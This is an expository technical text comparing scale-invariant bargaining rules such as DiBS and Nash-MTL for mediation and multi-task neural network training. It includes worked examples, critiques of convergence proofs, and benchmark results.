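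The mediator's problem includes a disagreement cost for each party, but the update never uses these costs, so DiBS can recommend something that a party would reject. Suppose Ann would rather have no bus stop than one more than 0.3 kilometres away, so her disagreement cost is 0.09, while Ben's is still 1. DiBS puts the stop at 0.5, whereas Nash's rule puts it at about 0.17, which both would accept.

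A mediator could fix this by first removing all decisions that someone would reject, which requires only the parties' rankings. Ben's preferred state on the remaining stretch is 0.3, so the stop would be at 0.15. The mediator would then be relying on sensitivity to unavailable options, which independence forbids.

### Does the process always settle down?

On a street, DiBS moves steadily towards the mean of the preferred states if the steps are small enough. In more dimensions, the pulls can interact in complicated ways. Gupta and colleagues state that DiBS reaches its set of resting points from any starting point if all costs are smooth and strongly convex and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. Strong convexity means the cost curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. This property depends on the scale, since x² has it and x⁴ does not. DiBS follows the same path for both,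 so the conditions need to hold only for some choice of scales.

The proof first treats the steps as infinitely small, so that the decision x moves continuously. Let h(x) be the combined pull with its sign reversed, so the decision moves in the direction −h(x). The goal is to show that the length of h keeps falling until the decision stops. This would follow if a small move in any direction u increased the pull against that move. This condition holds when uᵀJu is positive for every nonzero u, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how h changes as the decision moves.

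For each party, the proof that uᵀJu is positive for all moves covers only moves along the party's gradient and moves at right angles to it. Most moves combine both directions, which produces cross-terms that the proof leaves out.

We can check this with Ann's cost for the park and road, ½(x² + 20y²), at the point (1, 1/20). Her gradient there is (1, 1), and the Jacobian of her part of h is approximately

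| | Effect of a change in x | Effect of a change in y |
|---|---|---|
| On the first component of h | 1.060 | −7.045 |
| On the second component of h | 0.352 | 7.115 |

For example, the move u = (1, 0.4) is 0.7 times (1, 1) plus 0.3 times (1, −1). The part along the gradient contributes about 0.727 to uᵀJu, and the part at right angles contributes about 1.338. Both are positive, as in the proof, but the cross-terms contribute about −2.543, so the total is about −0.478. Equivalently, the symmetric part of the Jacobian has one negative eigenvalue, about −0.42, and one positive, about 8.60.

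This gap in the proof does not show that DiBS fails. If Ann were the only party, the decision would always move in a direction that lowers her cost and would reach her preferred state. The trouble arises with several parties, because their combined pull can move the decision both along and across one party's gradient. The Jacobian is also not symmetric, so the pull is not the gradient of any single cost that DiBS could be reducing, which rules out the most obvious alternative way to prove convergence.

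The paper appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, and its revised preprint still contains the same step. If uᵀJu were positive everywhere, DiBS would have at most one resting point, and the paper would not need to assume this for its result on independence.

The follow-up paper *Monotonic Transformation Invariant Multi-task Learning* (Murthy, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) cites the convergence result without repairing it. It adds a weaker result for nonconvex costs, under which DiBS repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to some Pareto stationary point if the path stays within a bounded region. It also describes a modified update that keeps the path bounded by pulling it back when it strays too far.

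Their proof also has a gap. It has to rule out a path that keeps returning to a point where the pulls do not cancel, and to do so it assumes a fixed limit on the number of steps the path spends away from that point on each loop. But the steps shrink towards zero, so covering the same distance takes more and more of them, and the assumption therefore excludes the loops that the proof is supposed to rule out.

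### Ten agents in formation

Gupta and colleagues tested DiBS in two experiments, both outside the conditions of their convergence theorem. In the first, ten simulated agents had to agree on where each should stand on a plane. All were drawn to a central point, but they also wanted to be close to agents in their own group, odd-numbered or even-numbered, and further from those in the other. The ideal distance was about 0.55 within a group and 2.75 between groups. A decision consisted of all ten positions, and each agent's cost was a nonconvex function of them.

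The agents started in a circle of radius 3. DiBS and a gradient method for Nash's rule each ran for 5,000 steps, while the researchers solved for the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome directly. The three formations were similar, though the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules put slightly more emphasis on keeping groups together, and DiBS put slightly more on keeping everyone near the centre.

Next, the researchers squared the odd agents' costs while keeping their signs, which did not change how these agents ranked the formations. The two standard rules then produced completely different outcomes that favoured the odd agents, while DiBS produced the same formation as before.

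Under Nash's rule, the change of scale again acted like a change in bargaining power. All the costs in this experiment were negative and the disagreement cost was zero, so squaring the odd agents' costs gave them twice the bargaining power of the even agents.

DiBS is stable because it is invariant, since the program receives the same directions and preferred states in both runs. The experiment mainly illustrates the theorem and checks the code. The first comparison is more informative because it suggests that DiBS can produce a sensible formation with nonconvex costs. But Gupta and colleagues judge the balance by looking at the formations, without a numerical measure of fairness.

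These agents also have no unique preferred state. An agent is equally satisfied with any formation in which it is at the centre and all the others are at the ideal distances from it, in any direction. DiBS requires the mediator to pick one of these formations for each agent and keep it throughout. The choice affects the distances in the update, so it can affect the outcome, but the agents' preferences give no basis for choosing one formation over another.

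### A portfolio from yes-or-no answers

The second experiment tested whether comparisons can replace exact directions. A mediator had to divide a shared fund among 5, 10, 20 or 50 stocks on behalf of ten investors. All the investors wanted low risk and high returns, but they judged both from periods of real price data ranging from five days to eight years. They also differed in how much risk they would accept for a higher return.

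For each number of stocks, the researchers created 100 random scenarios and ran DiBS on each, once with exact directions and once with directions estimated from comparisons. The second run allowed 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 questions per investor at each step. The researchers defined the error as the distance between the two final portfolios divided by the distance between the starting portfolio and the one found with exact directions. An error of 0 means that both runs reached the same portfolio, and an error of 1 means that the run with estimated directions ended as far from the exact-direction portfolio as it had started.

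Results were more accurate when the mediator asked more questions, and more questions were needed when there were more stocks. The median error stayed below 1 even when the mediator asked far fewer questions per step than there were stocks. The pattern was the same for groups of two, three and five investors.

Even the versions that need fewer questions would exhaust people. Each run could last up to 1,000 steps, so at ten questions per step, every investor could face 10,000 questions. The method is more practical if a program answers for the investor, but then someone has to make sure the program ranks portfolios as the investor would.

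The error measure shows how well comparisons reproduce DiBS, not whether the investors would consider its portfolio a good compromise. Even the version with exact directions may not have reached a resting point in every run. If a step would have made the amount in any stock negative, the program cut the step size tenfold, and it stopped once the step size fell below a tiny threshold. A run could therefore end because one stock had almost dropped out of the portfolio, even though the investors could still have gained by moving money among the others.

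## Balancing tasks in model training

DiBS was meant for parties whose utilities a mediator cannot see. Engineers who train neural networks can see the utilities, but they still have to decide how to compare their scales. For example, a self-driving car's network may have to label every pixel of a street photo as road, pedestrian, building and so on, and also estimate how far away each pixel is. Training one network for both tasks, known as multi-task learning, takes less computation than training two.

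When a network is trained both to estimate distances and to assign labels, each task has a loss, a number that measures the network's errors, and the aim is to make both losses small. The distance loss may be an average error in metres, while the labelling loss is usually based on the logarithm of a probability. The losses themselves don't determine how many metres of error should count as much as one unit of labelling loss. We could also square the distance loss without changing how it ranks any two networks.

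### How one task takes over

Let θ be the list of parameters that the tasks share, and gᵢ the gradient of task i's loss with respect to θ. The simplest method adds up the losses of all K tasks, so each training step is

new θ = θ − η(g₁ + … + g_K),

where η is the learning rate. More generally, if we subtract ηΔ from θ for some update Δ, loss i falls by about η times gᵢᵀΔ. If gᵢᵀΔ is negative, the loss rises.

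Suppose there are only two parameters, with g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−6, 8). The plain sum is (−5, 8), and a step of size η against it lowers the second loss by 94η but raises the first by 5η. If we divide the second loss by ten, its gradient becomes (−0.6, 0.8) and the sum becomes (0.4, 0.8). The step then lowers both the first loss and the rescaled second loss by 0.4η. Dividing the second loss by ten doesn't change how it ranks networks, but the step no longer harms the first task.

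*Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2022) identifies conflicts between task gradients, and the dominance of the largest gradient, as a main reason why a shared network often does worse than separate ones. Fixed weights can correct for the units of the losses, but gradient lengths also change during training, so weights that balance the tasks at the start may not do so later.

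### Bargaining over each update

Navon and colleagues proposed Nash-MTL, which treats every training step as a small bargaining problem. The tasks are the parties, and they can agree on any update Δ up to some small length ε. If they disagree, the network stays as it is. Task i's utility is gᵢᵀΔ, the approximate fall in its loss. Nash's rule then maximizes the product of these utilities, or equivalently the sum of their logarithms:

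log(g₁ᵀΔ) + … + log(g_KᵀΔ).

If all the utilities are positive, a longer update in the same direction increases them all, so the best update has length ε. It lies on the surface of a ball, and the gradient of the sum of logarithms must point straight outwards there, in the direction of Δ itself. This means that

g₁/(g₁ᵀΔ) + … + g_K/(g_KᵀΔ) = λΔ

for some positive number λ. The update is therefore a weighted sum of the gradients, α₁g₁ + … + α_Kg_K. If no gradient is a combination of the others, the weights must satisfy 1/(gᵢᵀΔ) = λαᵢ. Since λ affects only the length of the update, we can set it to 1, which gives gᵢᵀΔ = 1/αᵢ. If G is the matrix with the gradients as its columns, then Δ = Gα, and we can write the equations for all the tasks as

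GᵀGα = 1/α,

where 1/α is the list of the weights' reciprocals.

If the gradients are at right angles, each weight is 1/‖gᵢ‖, and the update is the sum of the gradients, each scaled to length one. Task i's weight rises to compensate when the other gradients work against it and falls when they help it.

### Why the scale of a loss drops out

Suppose we multiply task 1's loss by a positive number c, so its gradient becomes cg₁. Dividing α₁ by c and keeping the other weights fixed solves the new equations. Task 1 still contributes (α₁/c)(cg₁) = α₁g₁, so Δ is the same. Task 1's utility is now cg₁ᵀΔ = c/α₁, the reciprocal of its new weight, as the equations require. The other tasks' equations do not change. Since the equations have only one solution with positive weights, the update must be the same as before.

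The chain-rule argument from gradual bargaining shows that applying any smooth increasing function to a loss, affine or not, does not affect the exact rule, whatever the step size.

Nash's rule gave Ann a smaller share after we took the square root of her utility because it compared whole outcomes in that example, while here it compares only slopes. Murthy and colleagues describe the Nash solution as invariant only to affine changes of the losses, which is true if we apply Nash's rule once to the final losses, but not if we solve GᵀGα = 1/α.

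Navon and colleagues considered scale invariance the only one of Nash's axioms that is not natural in this setting, but they defended it because it stops one large gradient from dominating.

It also means an engineer cannot make a task more important by multiplying its loss by ten. *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023) therefore gives each task a preference pᵢ and maximizes the weighted sum of logarithms, as in the weighted Nash rules. The equation becomes GᵀGα = p/α, and the same argument shows that rescaling a loss does not change the update. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) applies Navon and colleagues' set-up to merging experts, the specialized parts of one large model.

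### Which other methods ignore the scale

Researchers have proposed many ways to combine gradients:

- MGDA takes the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the gradients.
- CAGrad looks near the average gradient for the update that most helps the task with the smallest improvement.
- PCGrad removes the part of each gradient that conflicts with another gradient, then averages the results.
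- FAMO adjusts the weights during training according to the values of the losses, to help the task that is improving least.
- IMTL-G, from Liu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Impartial Multi-Task Learning*, chooses an update with an equal projection onto every gradient.

The table applies these methods to the example above, with g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−6, 8). A score of 1 means the update lowers a task's loss as fast as any step of the same length could, and a negative score means the loss rises. CAGrad's search radius is 0.4 times the length of the average gradient, a setting Navon and colleagues used.

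| Method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Does it ignore smooth increasing changes of a loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | −0.53 | 1.00 | No |
| CAGrad | −0.15 | 0.88 | No |
| PCGrad | 0.08 | 0.75 | No |
| MGDA | 0.75 | 0.08 | No |
| FAMO | Depends on the losses | Depends on the losses | No |
| Nash-MTL, solved exactly | 0.45 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Sum of unit gradients | 0.45 | 0.45 | Yes |
| IMTL-G | 0.45 | 0.45 | Only partly |

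If we divide the second loss by ten, both gradients have length one, and every method in the table except FAMO scores 0.45 on both tasks. *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* (2025) proves more generally that CAGrad, Nash-MTL and IMTL-G all give two tasks equal weights when their gradients are equally long. The methods give different results when the lengths differ. Liu and colleagues observed that MGDA favours tasks with small gradients and PCGrad favours tasks with large ones.

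Hu, Ho and Yu (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization*, show that the plain sum, Nash-MTL and MGDA belong to one family. Each maximizes a power mean of the utilities gᵢᵀΔ, with a penalty on long updates. The exponent p is 1 for the plain sum, while Nash-MTL and MGDA are the limits as p approaches 0 and minus infinity. Multiplying one gradient by c multiplies its term in the mean by cᵖ, which changes the balance between tasks except in the limit where p approaches 0, so Nash-MTL is the only method in this family that is invariant to such rescaling.

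In machine learning, "scale-invariant" often means only that multiplying a loss by a constant does not affect training. Navon and colleagues included one such method in their experiments. It minimizes the sum of the losses' logarithms. Multiplying a loss by ten adds a constant to its logarithm, so training does not change, but squaring a loss doubles its logarithm and therefore its weight in the sum.

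IMTL-G is also not fully invariant to the scales of the losses. Its weights must sum to one, so the length of its update depends on those scales. Liu and colleagues state that the direction does not, but with three or more tasks, rescaling a loss can reverse it. Suppose the gradients are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (⅔, ⅔, ⅓). The weights are 1, 1 and −1, and the update (⅓, ⅓, −⅓) lowers all three losses. If we divide the third loss by four, the weights become −½, −½ and 2, and the update becomes (−1/6, −1/6, 1/6), which raises all three.

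### The case for using gradient lengths

Gradient descent on a single objective takes small steps when the gradient is small. In *Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization*, Quinton and Rey (2024) argue that with several objectives, each gradient should likewise contribute to the update in proportion to its length, a property they call linearity under scaling.

No useful method can produce an update that scales linearly with the gradients and also ignore the scales of the losses. If we double all the gradients, the update would have to both double and stay the same, which is possible only if it is zero.

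Quinton and Rey's own method, UPGrad, replaces each gradient with the closest vector that does not conflict with any gradient, and averages the results. In the two-task example, the gradients become (0.64, 0.48) and (0, 8), and their average is (0.32, 4.24). With two tasks, UPGrad always gives the same direction as PCGrad. If we multiply the second loss by a very large number, the direction approaches (0, 1), and the first task makes almost no progress. A badly scaled loss can therefore stall another task under UPGrad, but it cannot make that task worse if the steps are small enough.

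They tested the methods by training small image classifiers and treating every training image as a separate task. The table shows the percentage of new images that the networks classified correctly on three of their six datasets:

| Method | Objects (CIFAR-10) | Satellite images (EuroSAT) | House numbers (SVHN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gradient | 47.7 | 68.5 | 69.6 |
| UPGrad | 48.1 | 73.0 | 69.7 |
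| IMTL-G | 44.8 | 65.2 | 58.7 |
| Nash-MTL | 31.3 | 60.8 | 39.7 |

All the images in this experiment used the same loss function, so their losses were on a common scale. A short gradient usually meant that the network already classified the image well. Nash-MTL ignores gradient length, so it can give such an image as much influence as one that the network gets badly wrong. The results support using gradient lengths when losses are comparable, but not necessarily when one loss is in metres and another is a logarithm.

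### From DiBS to DiBS-MTL

DiBS requires each party's preferred state. For a task, that is the set of parameters with the lowest loss on that task alone, which can be found only by training a separate network. DiBS-MTL, Murthy and colleagues' version for training, uses only a small region of radius ε around the current parameters and treats each loss as linear there, so a task's preferred state is a step of length ε directly opposite its gradient. DiBS-MTL takes one or more DiBS steps from the current parameters, uses the result to update the network, and repeats the process with new gradients.

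In the one-step version, all the preferred states are equally far away, so the distances have no effect on the balance. The update is simply the sum of the unit gradients,

Δ = g₁/‖g₁‖ + … + g_K/‖g_K‖,

and the learning rate takes care of ε. This is the rule that Gupta and colleagues had rejected because it left Ann and Ben's bus stop wherever the mediator first put it. It is exactly invariant and, unlike Nash-MTL, does not have to solve an equation at every step.

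However, with three or more tasks, summing the unit gradients can help the majority of tasks while harming a minority. Suppose two tasks have gradients very close to (1, 0), and a third has the gradient (−0.8, 0.6). The sum of the unit gradients is about (1.2, 0.6). On the scale used in the table of methods, the first two tasks score 0.89 and the third scores −0.45. Nash-MTL's exact update scores about 0.41, 0.41 and 0.22. It can never give a task a negative score, because the logarithm of a negative utility is undefined.

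Taking several DiBS steps can reduce this problem. After the first step, the third task is further from its preferred state than the other tasks are from theirs, so it has more influence on the next step.

### Two tasks, one direction

With two tasks, one-step DiBS-MTL, Nash-MTL and IMTL-G all move along the bisector of the angle between the gradients. Let c be the cosine of this angle, and u₁ and u₂ the unit gradients. Solving Nash-MTL's equation gives both unit gradients the weight 1/√(1 + c). IMTL-G also gives them equal weights, since only the bisector has equal projections onto both. The three updates differ only in length:

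| Method | Update | Length |
|---|---|---|
| One-step DiBS-MTL | u₁ + u₂ | √(2 + 2c) |
| Nash-MTL | (u₁ + u₂)/√(1 + c) | √2 |
| IMTL-G | (u₁ + u₂) × ‖g₁‖‖g₂‖/(‖g₁‖ + ‖g₂‖) | √(2 + 2c) × ‖g₁‖‖g₂‖/(‖g₁‖ + ‖g₂‖) |

As the gradients approach opposite directions, the first and third updates shrink to zero, while the Nash-MTL update keeps the same length. When the gradients are exactly opposed, no small step helps both tasks, and all three methods stop.

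Murthy and colleagues use an example of this kind to criticize IMTL-G. The two losses are the squared distances from (x, y) to the points (0, 1) and (0, −1). The gradients point in opposite directions everywhere on the line between those points, so IMTL-G can stop at (0, 0.9), where the first task has a much lower loss than the second. They point out that DiBS would move on to (0, 0). But DiBS-MTL, like IMTL-G, would stay at (0, 0.9), however many DiBS steps it takes per update, because the two preferred states are both at distance ε in opposite directions and the pulls toward them always cancel.

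Starting away from the line does not guarantee a balanced result either. If the steps are small, a move along the bisector reduces the distances to the two preferred points by equal amounts, so the task that starts closer to its preferred point keeps its whole advantage. From (1, 0.9), for example, all three methods end near (0, 0.57). The first task's distance falls from about 1.00 to 0.43, and the second's from about 2.15 to 1.57.

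### Does training settle down?

As noted earlier, Murthy and colleagues' convergence proof for nonconvex losses wrongly assumes a fixed limit on the number of steps in each loop. The proof uses no property of DiBS except that the combined pull is continuous and bounded. If it were valid, a path in a rotating field would also have to come arbitrarily close to a point where the pull is zero. Suppose step k moves a point from (x, y) to (x − y/k, y + x/k). The pull is zero only at the origin, and the step sizes 1/k satisfy the theorem's conditions. A path that starts at distance 1 from the origin circles it forever and drifts outwards to a distance of about 1.92, never getting closer than where it started. Each loop eventually takes about 535 times as many steps as the one before, so no fixed limit can hold.

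A correct proof would have to use some property that DiBS has and the rotating field lacks, though this example does not show that DiBS itself can cycle. The theorem also assumes that the preferred states stay fixed, whereas in DiBS-MTL they change as the network changes.

Hu and colleagues prove that training approaches Pareto stationarity if the losses are smooth and bounded below, the steps are small enough, and every update is a weighted average of the gradients that conflicts with none of them. With two tasks, the bisector never conflicts with either gradient, and scaling it so that the weights sum to one gives IMTL-G's update, which meets both conditions on updates. With more tasks, the sum of unit gradients can conflict with one of the gradients, as in the majority example, so the result does not apply.

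### A robot with transformed rewards

Murthy and colleagues tested one-step DiBS-MTL on Meta-World MT10, in which a simulated robot arm learns ten tasks, such as opening a window and inserting a peg. The robot learns by reinforcement learning, trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. In each of three versions of the experiment, the researchers transformed the reward r for one task. They changed it to r⁴ with the sign of r preserved for reaching, to eʳ for opening a window, and to (5 + r)⁴ for inserting a peg.

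The table shows the average success rate over all ten tasks and ten runs, at the best checkpoint. Uncertainty weighting sets each task's weight from an estimate of its uncertainty. FairGrad generalizes Nash-MTL.

| Method | Original rewards | Reaching transformed | Window transformed | Peg transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step DiBS-MTL | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| FAMO | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
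| Plain sum | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Uncertainty weighting | 0.83 | 0.65 | Diverged | 0.42 |
| CAGrad | 0.95 | 0.69 | Diverged | Diverged |
| FairGrad | 0.95 | 0.29 | Diverged | Diverged |
| Nash-MTL | 0.97 | Diverged | Diverged | Diverged |

DiBS-MTL does worse than four of the other six methods with the original rewards, but better than all six after each transformation. An engineer who doesn't trust the scale of the rewards may reasonably accept a lower success rate with the original rewards to avoid the failures that occur after the transformations.

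### Why Nash-MTL failed

Nash-MTL's exact rule has the same invariance as DiBS-MTL, so the difference in these results must have another cause. The experiment also transforms rewards rather than losses, which complicates the results for every method. The robot tries to maximize its total reward over many moves, and transforming each reward can change how the totals rank. For example, ten rewards of 1 add up to more than a single reward of 3, but if we raise each reward to the fourth power, the single reward is larger, at 81 to 10.

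The transformation can therefore change which behaviour is best, so neither method's invariance applies. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that the losses may not change monotonically, but expect a good policy for the original rewards to do well on the transformed ones too. If DiBS-MTL were invariant to these changes, its success rates would differ only by chance, but its success rate drops from 0.89 to 0.70 with the transformed peg reward, a difference of more than four standard errors.

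This does not explain why Nash-MTL diverged while DiBS-MTL kept working. One possible cause is Nash-MTL's solver, which finds the weights by solving a series of approximate problems. When Navon and colleagues tested it on indoor scenes, solving one approximate problem satisfied the equation in 91.5 percent of training steps, and solving 20 satisfied it in 93.5 percent. They used only one in their robot experiments to save time.

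Badly scaled losses probably make the equation harder to solve. If one gradient is 10,000 times as long as another, the entries of GᵀG can differ by a factor of 100 million. Dividing each gradient by its length before solving would avoid this without changing the exact answer.

Reusing old weights can also break the invariance. Calculating new weights at every step is slow, so Navon and colleagues also tried doing it once every 50 or 100 steps. On MT10, this reduced the time per episode from 40.7 seconds to about 8 and the success rate from 0.91 to between 0.85 and 0.87. Old weights still cancel a constant factor in a loss, but not a nonaffine change, because its slope varies with the loss. Suppose we replace a loss ℓ with ℓ⁴, which has slope 4ℓ³. If ℓ then doubles before the next weight update, the task's weighted gradient becomes eight times as large as it should be. Murthy and colleagues'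 settings specify new weights at every step, so reused weights probably do not explain their failures.

Clipping is a less likely cause. According to Hu and colleagues, the official code limits the length of Nash-MTL's update, to 1 by default, but shortening the whole update does not favour any task. However, the update also stays the same length near a stationary point, where training should slow down. Hu and colleagues left the original method out of a test on fair classification because it was unstable. Training became much smoother when they made the weights sum to one, but this change loses some invariance, because the length of each step then depends on the scales of the losses, as in IMTL-G.

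A smaller test by Murthy and colleagues, with two losses and no rewards, gives clearer evidence. They raised one loss to the fourth power, keeping its sign. DiBS-MTL still reached the same points, but Nash-MTL and IMTL-G did not. All three methods give the same direction for two tasks when computed exactly, so the difference must come from step lengths or numerical errors. DiBS-MTL's practical advantage over Nash-MTL is that its rule is easier to compute accurately, though the rule is no more invariant.

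### Three standard benchmarks

Murthy and colleagues also tested whether DiBS-MTL works well on ordinary, untransformed losses, using three common benchmarks. NYU-v2 has three tasks on photos of indoor scenes, QM9 requires predicting 11 properties of molecules, and Cityscapes has the pixel-labelling and distance tasks on street photos. The table shows the average percentage by which each method does worse than a separate network for each task. Negative numbers mean that the shared network is better. LDC is a recent method designed to limit the discrepancy between losses.

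| Method and source | NYU-v2 | QM9 | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, Navon and colleagues | 5.59 | 177.6 | 22.60 |
| Plain sum, Murthy and colleagues | 3.06 | 167.16 | 87.64 |
| Nash-MTL, Navon and colleagues | −4.04 | 62.0 | 6.82 |
| Nash-MTL, Murthy and colleagues | −3.98 | 165.12 | 25.30 |
| One-step DiBS-MTL | −4.11 | 71.83 | 29.10 |
| Ten-step DiBS-MTL | −4.74 | 67.37 | 23.34 |
| LDC, Murthy and colleagues | −3.24 | 68.79 | 12.93 |

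On NYU-v2, Nash-MTL and DiBS-MTL are less than one percentage point apart. Each figure is an average of only three runs, and Murthy and colleagues do not report how much the runs varied, so the result is best treated as a tie. The one-step version of DiBS-MTL took 819 minutes, compared with 1,031 for Nash-MTL. On QM9, the two took almost the same time.

DiBS-MTL's large lead over Nash-MTL on QM9 depends on a surprisingly weak Nash-MTL baseline. The DiBS-MTL and Nash-MTL papers report similar figures for the plain sum, but their figures for Nash-MTL differ by more than 100 percentage points. In Murthy and colleagues' run, Nash-MTL's errors are close to those of the plain sum on all 11 properties. For the property with the largest relative error, they report 5.05 for Nash-MTL and 5.13 for the plain sum, whereas Navon and colleagues reported 2.42 and 5.19.

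We would expect this if Nash-MTL's weights had stayed nearly equal throughout training, perhaps because the solver failed, but Murthy and colleagues do not report the weights. Even the best version of DiBS-MTL is slightly worse than the original figure of 62.0.

The Cityscapes results are also hard to compare across the two papers, because Murthy and colleagues trained for 300 passes through the data and Navon and colleagues for 200, and their figures for the plain sum are very different. In Murthy and colleagues' experiment, LDC does much better than any version of DiBS-MTL. Nearly all of one-step DiBS-MTL's 29 percent deficit comes from one of four measures, the relative error in distance, which is about twice that of a separate network. DiBS-MTL is slightly better than a separate network on both measures of labelling accuracy.

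Since Cityscapes has only two tasks, Nash-MTL and every version of DiBS-MTL should choose the same direction from the same gradients. The differences between their scores therefore come from step lengths, implementation and chance, and are not evidence that one bargaining solution is fairer than another.

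## How much weight tuning does invariance save?

An objective's weight both converts units and reflects how important the objective is. Suppose an engineer trains one network to estimate distances and label pixels, and gives the distance loss a weight of 0.2. The weight may be low because distances matter less than labels, or because the distance loss happens to be large. If the engineer starts recording distances in centimetres instead of metres, the average error becomes 100 times as large, and the weight has to fall to 0.002 to keep the training the same, even though the engineer's priorities have not changed.

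We can write a weight as wᵢ = pᵢ/sᵢ, where pᵢ is the objective's importance and sᵢ is the scale of its loss. A weighted sum uses only the quotient, while an invariant rule needs pᵢ but not sᵢ. If two objectives have importance 3 and 1, the weighted version of Nash-MTL will slow improvement on the first by 1 percent when this speeds up improvement on the second by more than about 3 percent. The engineer can choose the importance values without knowing the units of the losses.

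A fixed weight, like the reused weights in Nash-MTL, cannot cancel a nonaffine change of scale.

### The cost of searching by grid

Multiplying all the weights by the same number changes only the step size, so K objectives leave K − 1 ratios to choose. Trying every combination of five values per ratio takes 5^(K−1) training runs, or 125 for four objectives and about two million for ten.

Invariance can narrow the range of each weight ratio, but it does not reduce the number of ratios. Suppose we try ratios in steps of a factor of three. If the units could put the right ratio anywhere between 1/729 and 729, each ratio has 13 values to try, so four objectives, which have three ratios, take 2,197 runs. If only importance is in doubt, the values ⅓, 1 and 3 may be enough, and the search takes 27 runs. An engineer who treats all objectives as equally important needs just one. With ten objectives,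 though, even three values per ratio take 19,683 runs, so a full search over priorities remains impractical.

A better search can also reduce weight tuning. *EMORL* (2025) describes a way to combine language models, each fine-tuned for a separate objective. For three objectives, the search tries a coarse grid of 27 weight combinations, narrows to the best region and repeats. It needs 135 evaluations, compared with 32,768 for a full grid of the same precision. This works if the good weights lie close together, but the number of evaluations still grows exponentially with the number of objectives. By the same formula, ten objectives would take about 295,000 evaluations.

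### Compromises that fixed weights cannot reach

Some compromises are out of reach however many weights we try. Suppose an engineer can choose among three networks with these losses:

| Network | Loss on task 1 | Loss on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 |
| B | 9 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 6 |

No network is better than C on both tasks, and C is the only balanced choice. But if the weights add up to 1, C's weighted loss is always 6 and at least one of A and B has a weighted loss of 5 or less, so scalarization never selects C. Nash's rule does select C if disagreement means a loss of 10 on each task, because the product of the gains is 9 for A and B and 16 for C.

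No choice of weights selects C because the Pareto surface bends inwards between A and B. The bend depends on how we measure the losses. If we square them all, A and B each total 82 and C totals 72, so equal weights now select C, although each loss still ranks the three options in the same order.

*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) studies when this happens in simple linear networks whose tasks share a hidden layer. If the layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, one network can do as well as possible on every task at once. With a single unit, the possible results form several curved surfaces, and balanced compromises can lie in the valleys where these surfaces meet.

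In general, fixed weights can reach every efficient compromise of a one-unit network only if we can make all pairs of tasks agree by reversing the signs of some targets. Two tasks agree if their best linear predictions are not negatively correlated. Three tasks that all conflict with one another don't meet this condition, because reversing one still leaves the other two in conflict. Hu and colleagues calculate that the chance of randomly drawn tasks meeting it falls exponentially as the number of tasks grows.

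They then trained a one-unit network to predict three torques in a robot, using 100,000 random sets of task weights. The results clustered near the corners and edges of the Pareto surface, where one or two tasks do well at the expense of the rest. MGDA found more balanced results in the middle. The experiment shows that weights can miss good compromises, but not that an invariant rule would pick the best one, because MGDA depends on the scales of the losses.

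Hu and colleagues also suggest choosing at random between two trained networks for each input as a remedy. Like Nash's lotteries, this makes the set of possible average losses convex. Tossing a coin between A and B gives an average loss of 5 on each task, which is better than C. But a self-driving car needs distances and labels for the same photo, and the coin toss would always give it one good answer and one bad one.

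### Do tuned weights do just as well?

Two studies from 2022 argued that researchers had underestimated the plain sum. In one, *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) left every weight at 1 and tuned only standard settings, such as regularization, which discourages a network from memorizing its training data. They compared this with MGDA, PCGrad, IMTL and other specialized methods on overlapping digits, 40 facial attributes, street scenes and simulated robot tasks, and none consistently did better than the plain sum.

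The plain sum was also much faster. PCGrad took about 35 times as long on the facial attributes. On 50 robot tasks, one run took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad or MGDA.

This is weaker evidence against balancing methods than it seems, for two reasons. In the robot experiments, Kurin and colleagues normalized the rewards before training, which already dealt with part of the unit problem. On street scenes, they could pick a different checkpoint of the network for each measure of performance, so no single checkpoint had to do well on all of them.

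Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, did tune the weights. They trained networks to translate English into two languages, such as French and Chinese, and varied how often each language appeared in training, which has the same effect as weighting its loss. For each pair of languages, they trained 54 models, one for each combination of nine proportions and six learning rates. The multi-task optimization methods reached only compromises that some fixed weighting could match or beat. These methods included IMTL, whose gradient rule moves in the same direction as Nash-MTL's when there are two tasks.

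MGDA slowed training from 11.5 to 4.8 steps per second. With fixed weights, Xin and colleagues could train a network four times as deep at a similar speed, and the larger network improved both translations.

Their results on street scenes show how much a weight can depend on units. Most of the best compromises gave the labelling loss a weight below 0.2. That loss was about ten times as large as the distance loss, so a weight of about 0.09 would make the two weighted losses equal. An engineer who read 0.2 as a measure of priority would conclude that labels mattered less than distance, when they may have mattered more.

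Comparing methods also requires deciding how much each objective matters. MGDA did better than PCGrad when French counted for 90 percent of the final score, but PCGrad did better when both languages counted equally. Xin and colleagues call their own grid search "computationally prohibitive", so their case for fixed weights depends on someone being able to find good ones.

More recent work suggests that the plain sum does well mainly when the tasks do not interfere much. *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* made a street-scene problem harder in stages. The plain sum kept up with IMTL on two tasks, fell behind when a third was added, and fell further behind when the number of object classes rose from 7 to 19. The paper also found that fixed weights could compete with special methods, but it reports no known way to predict those weights accurately.

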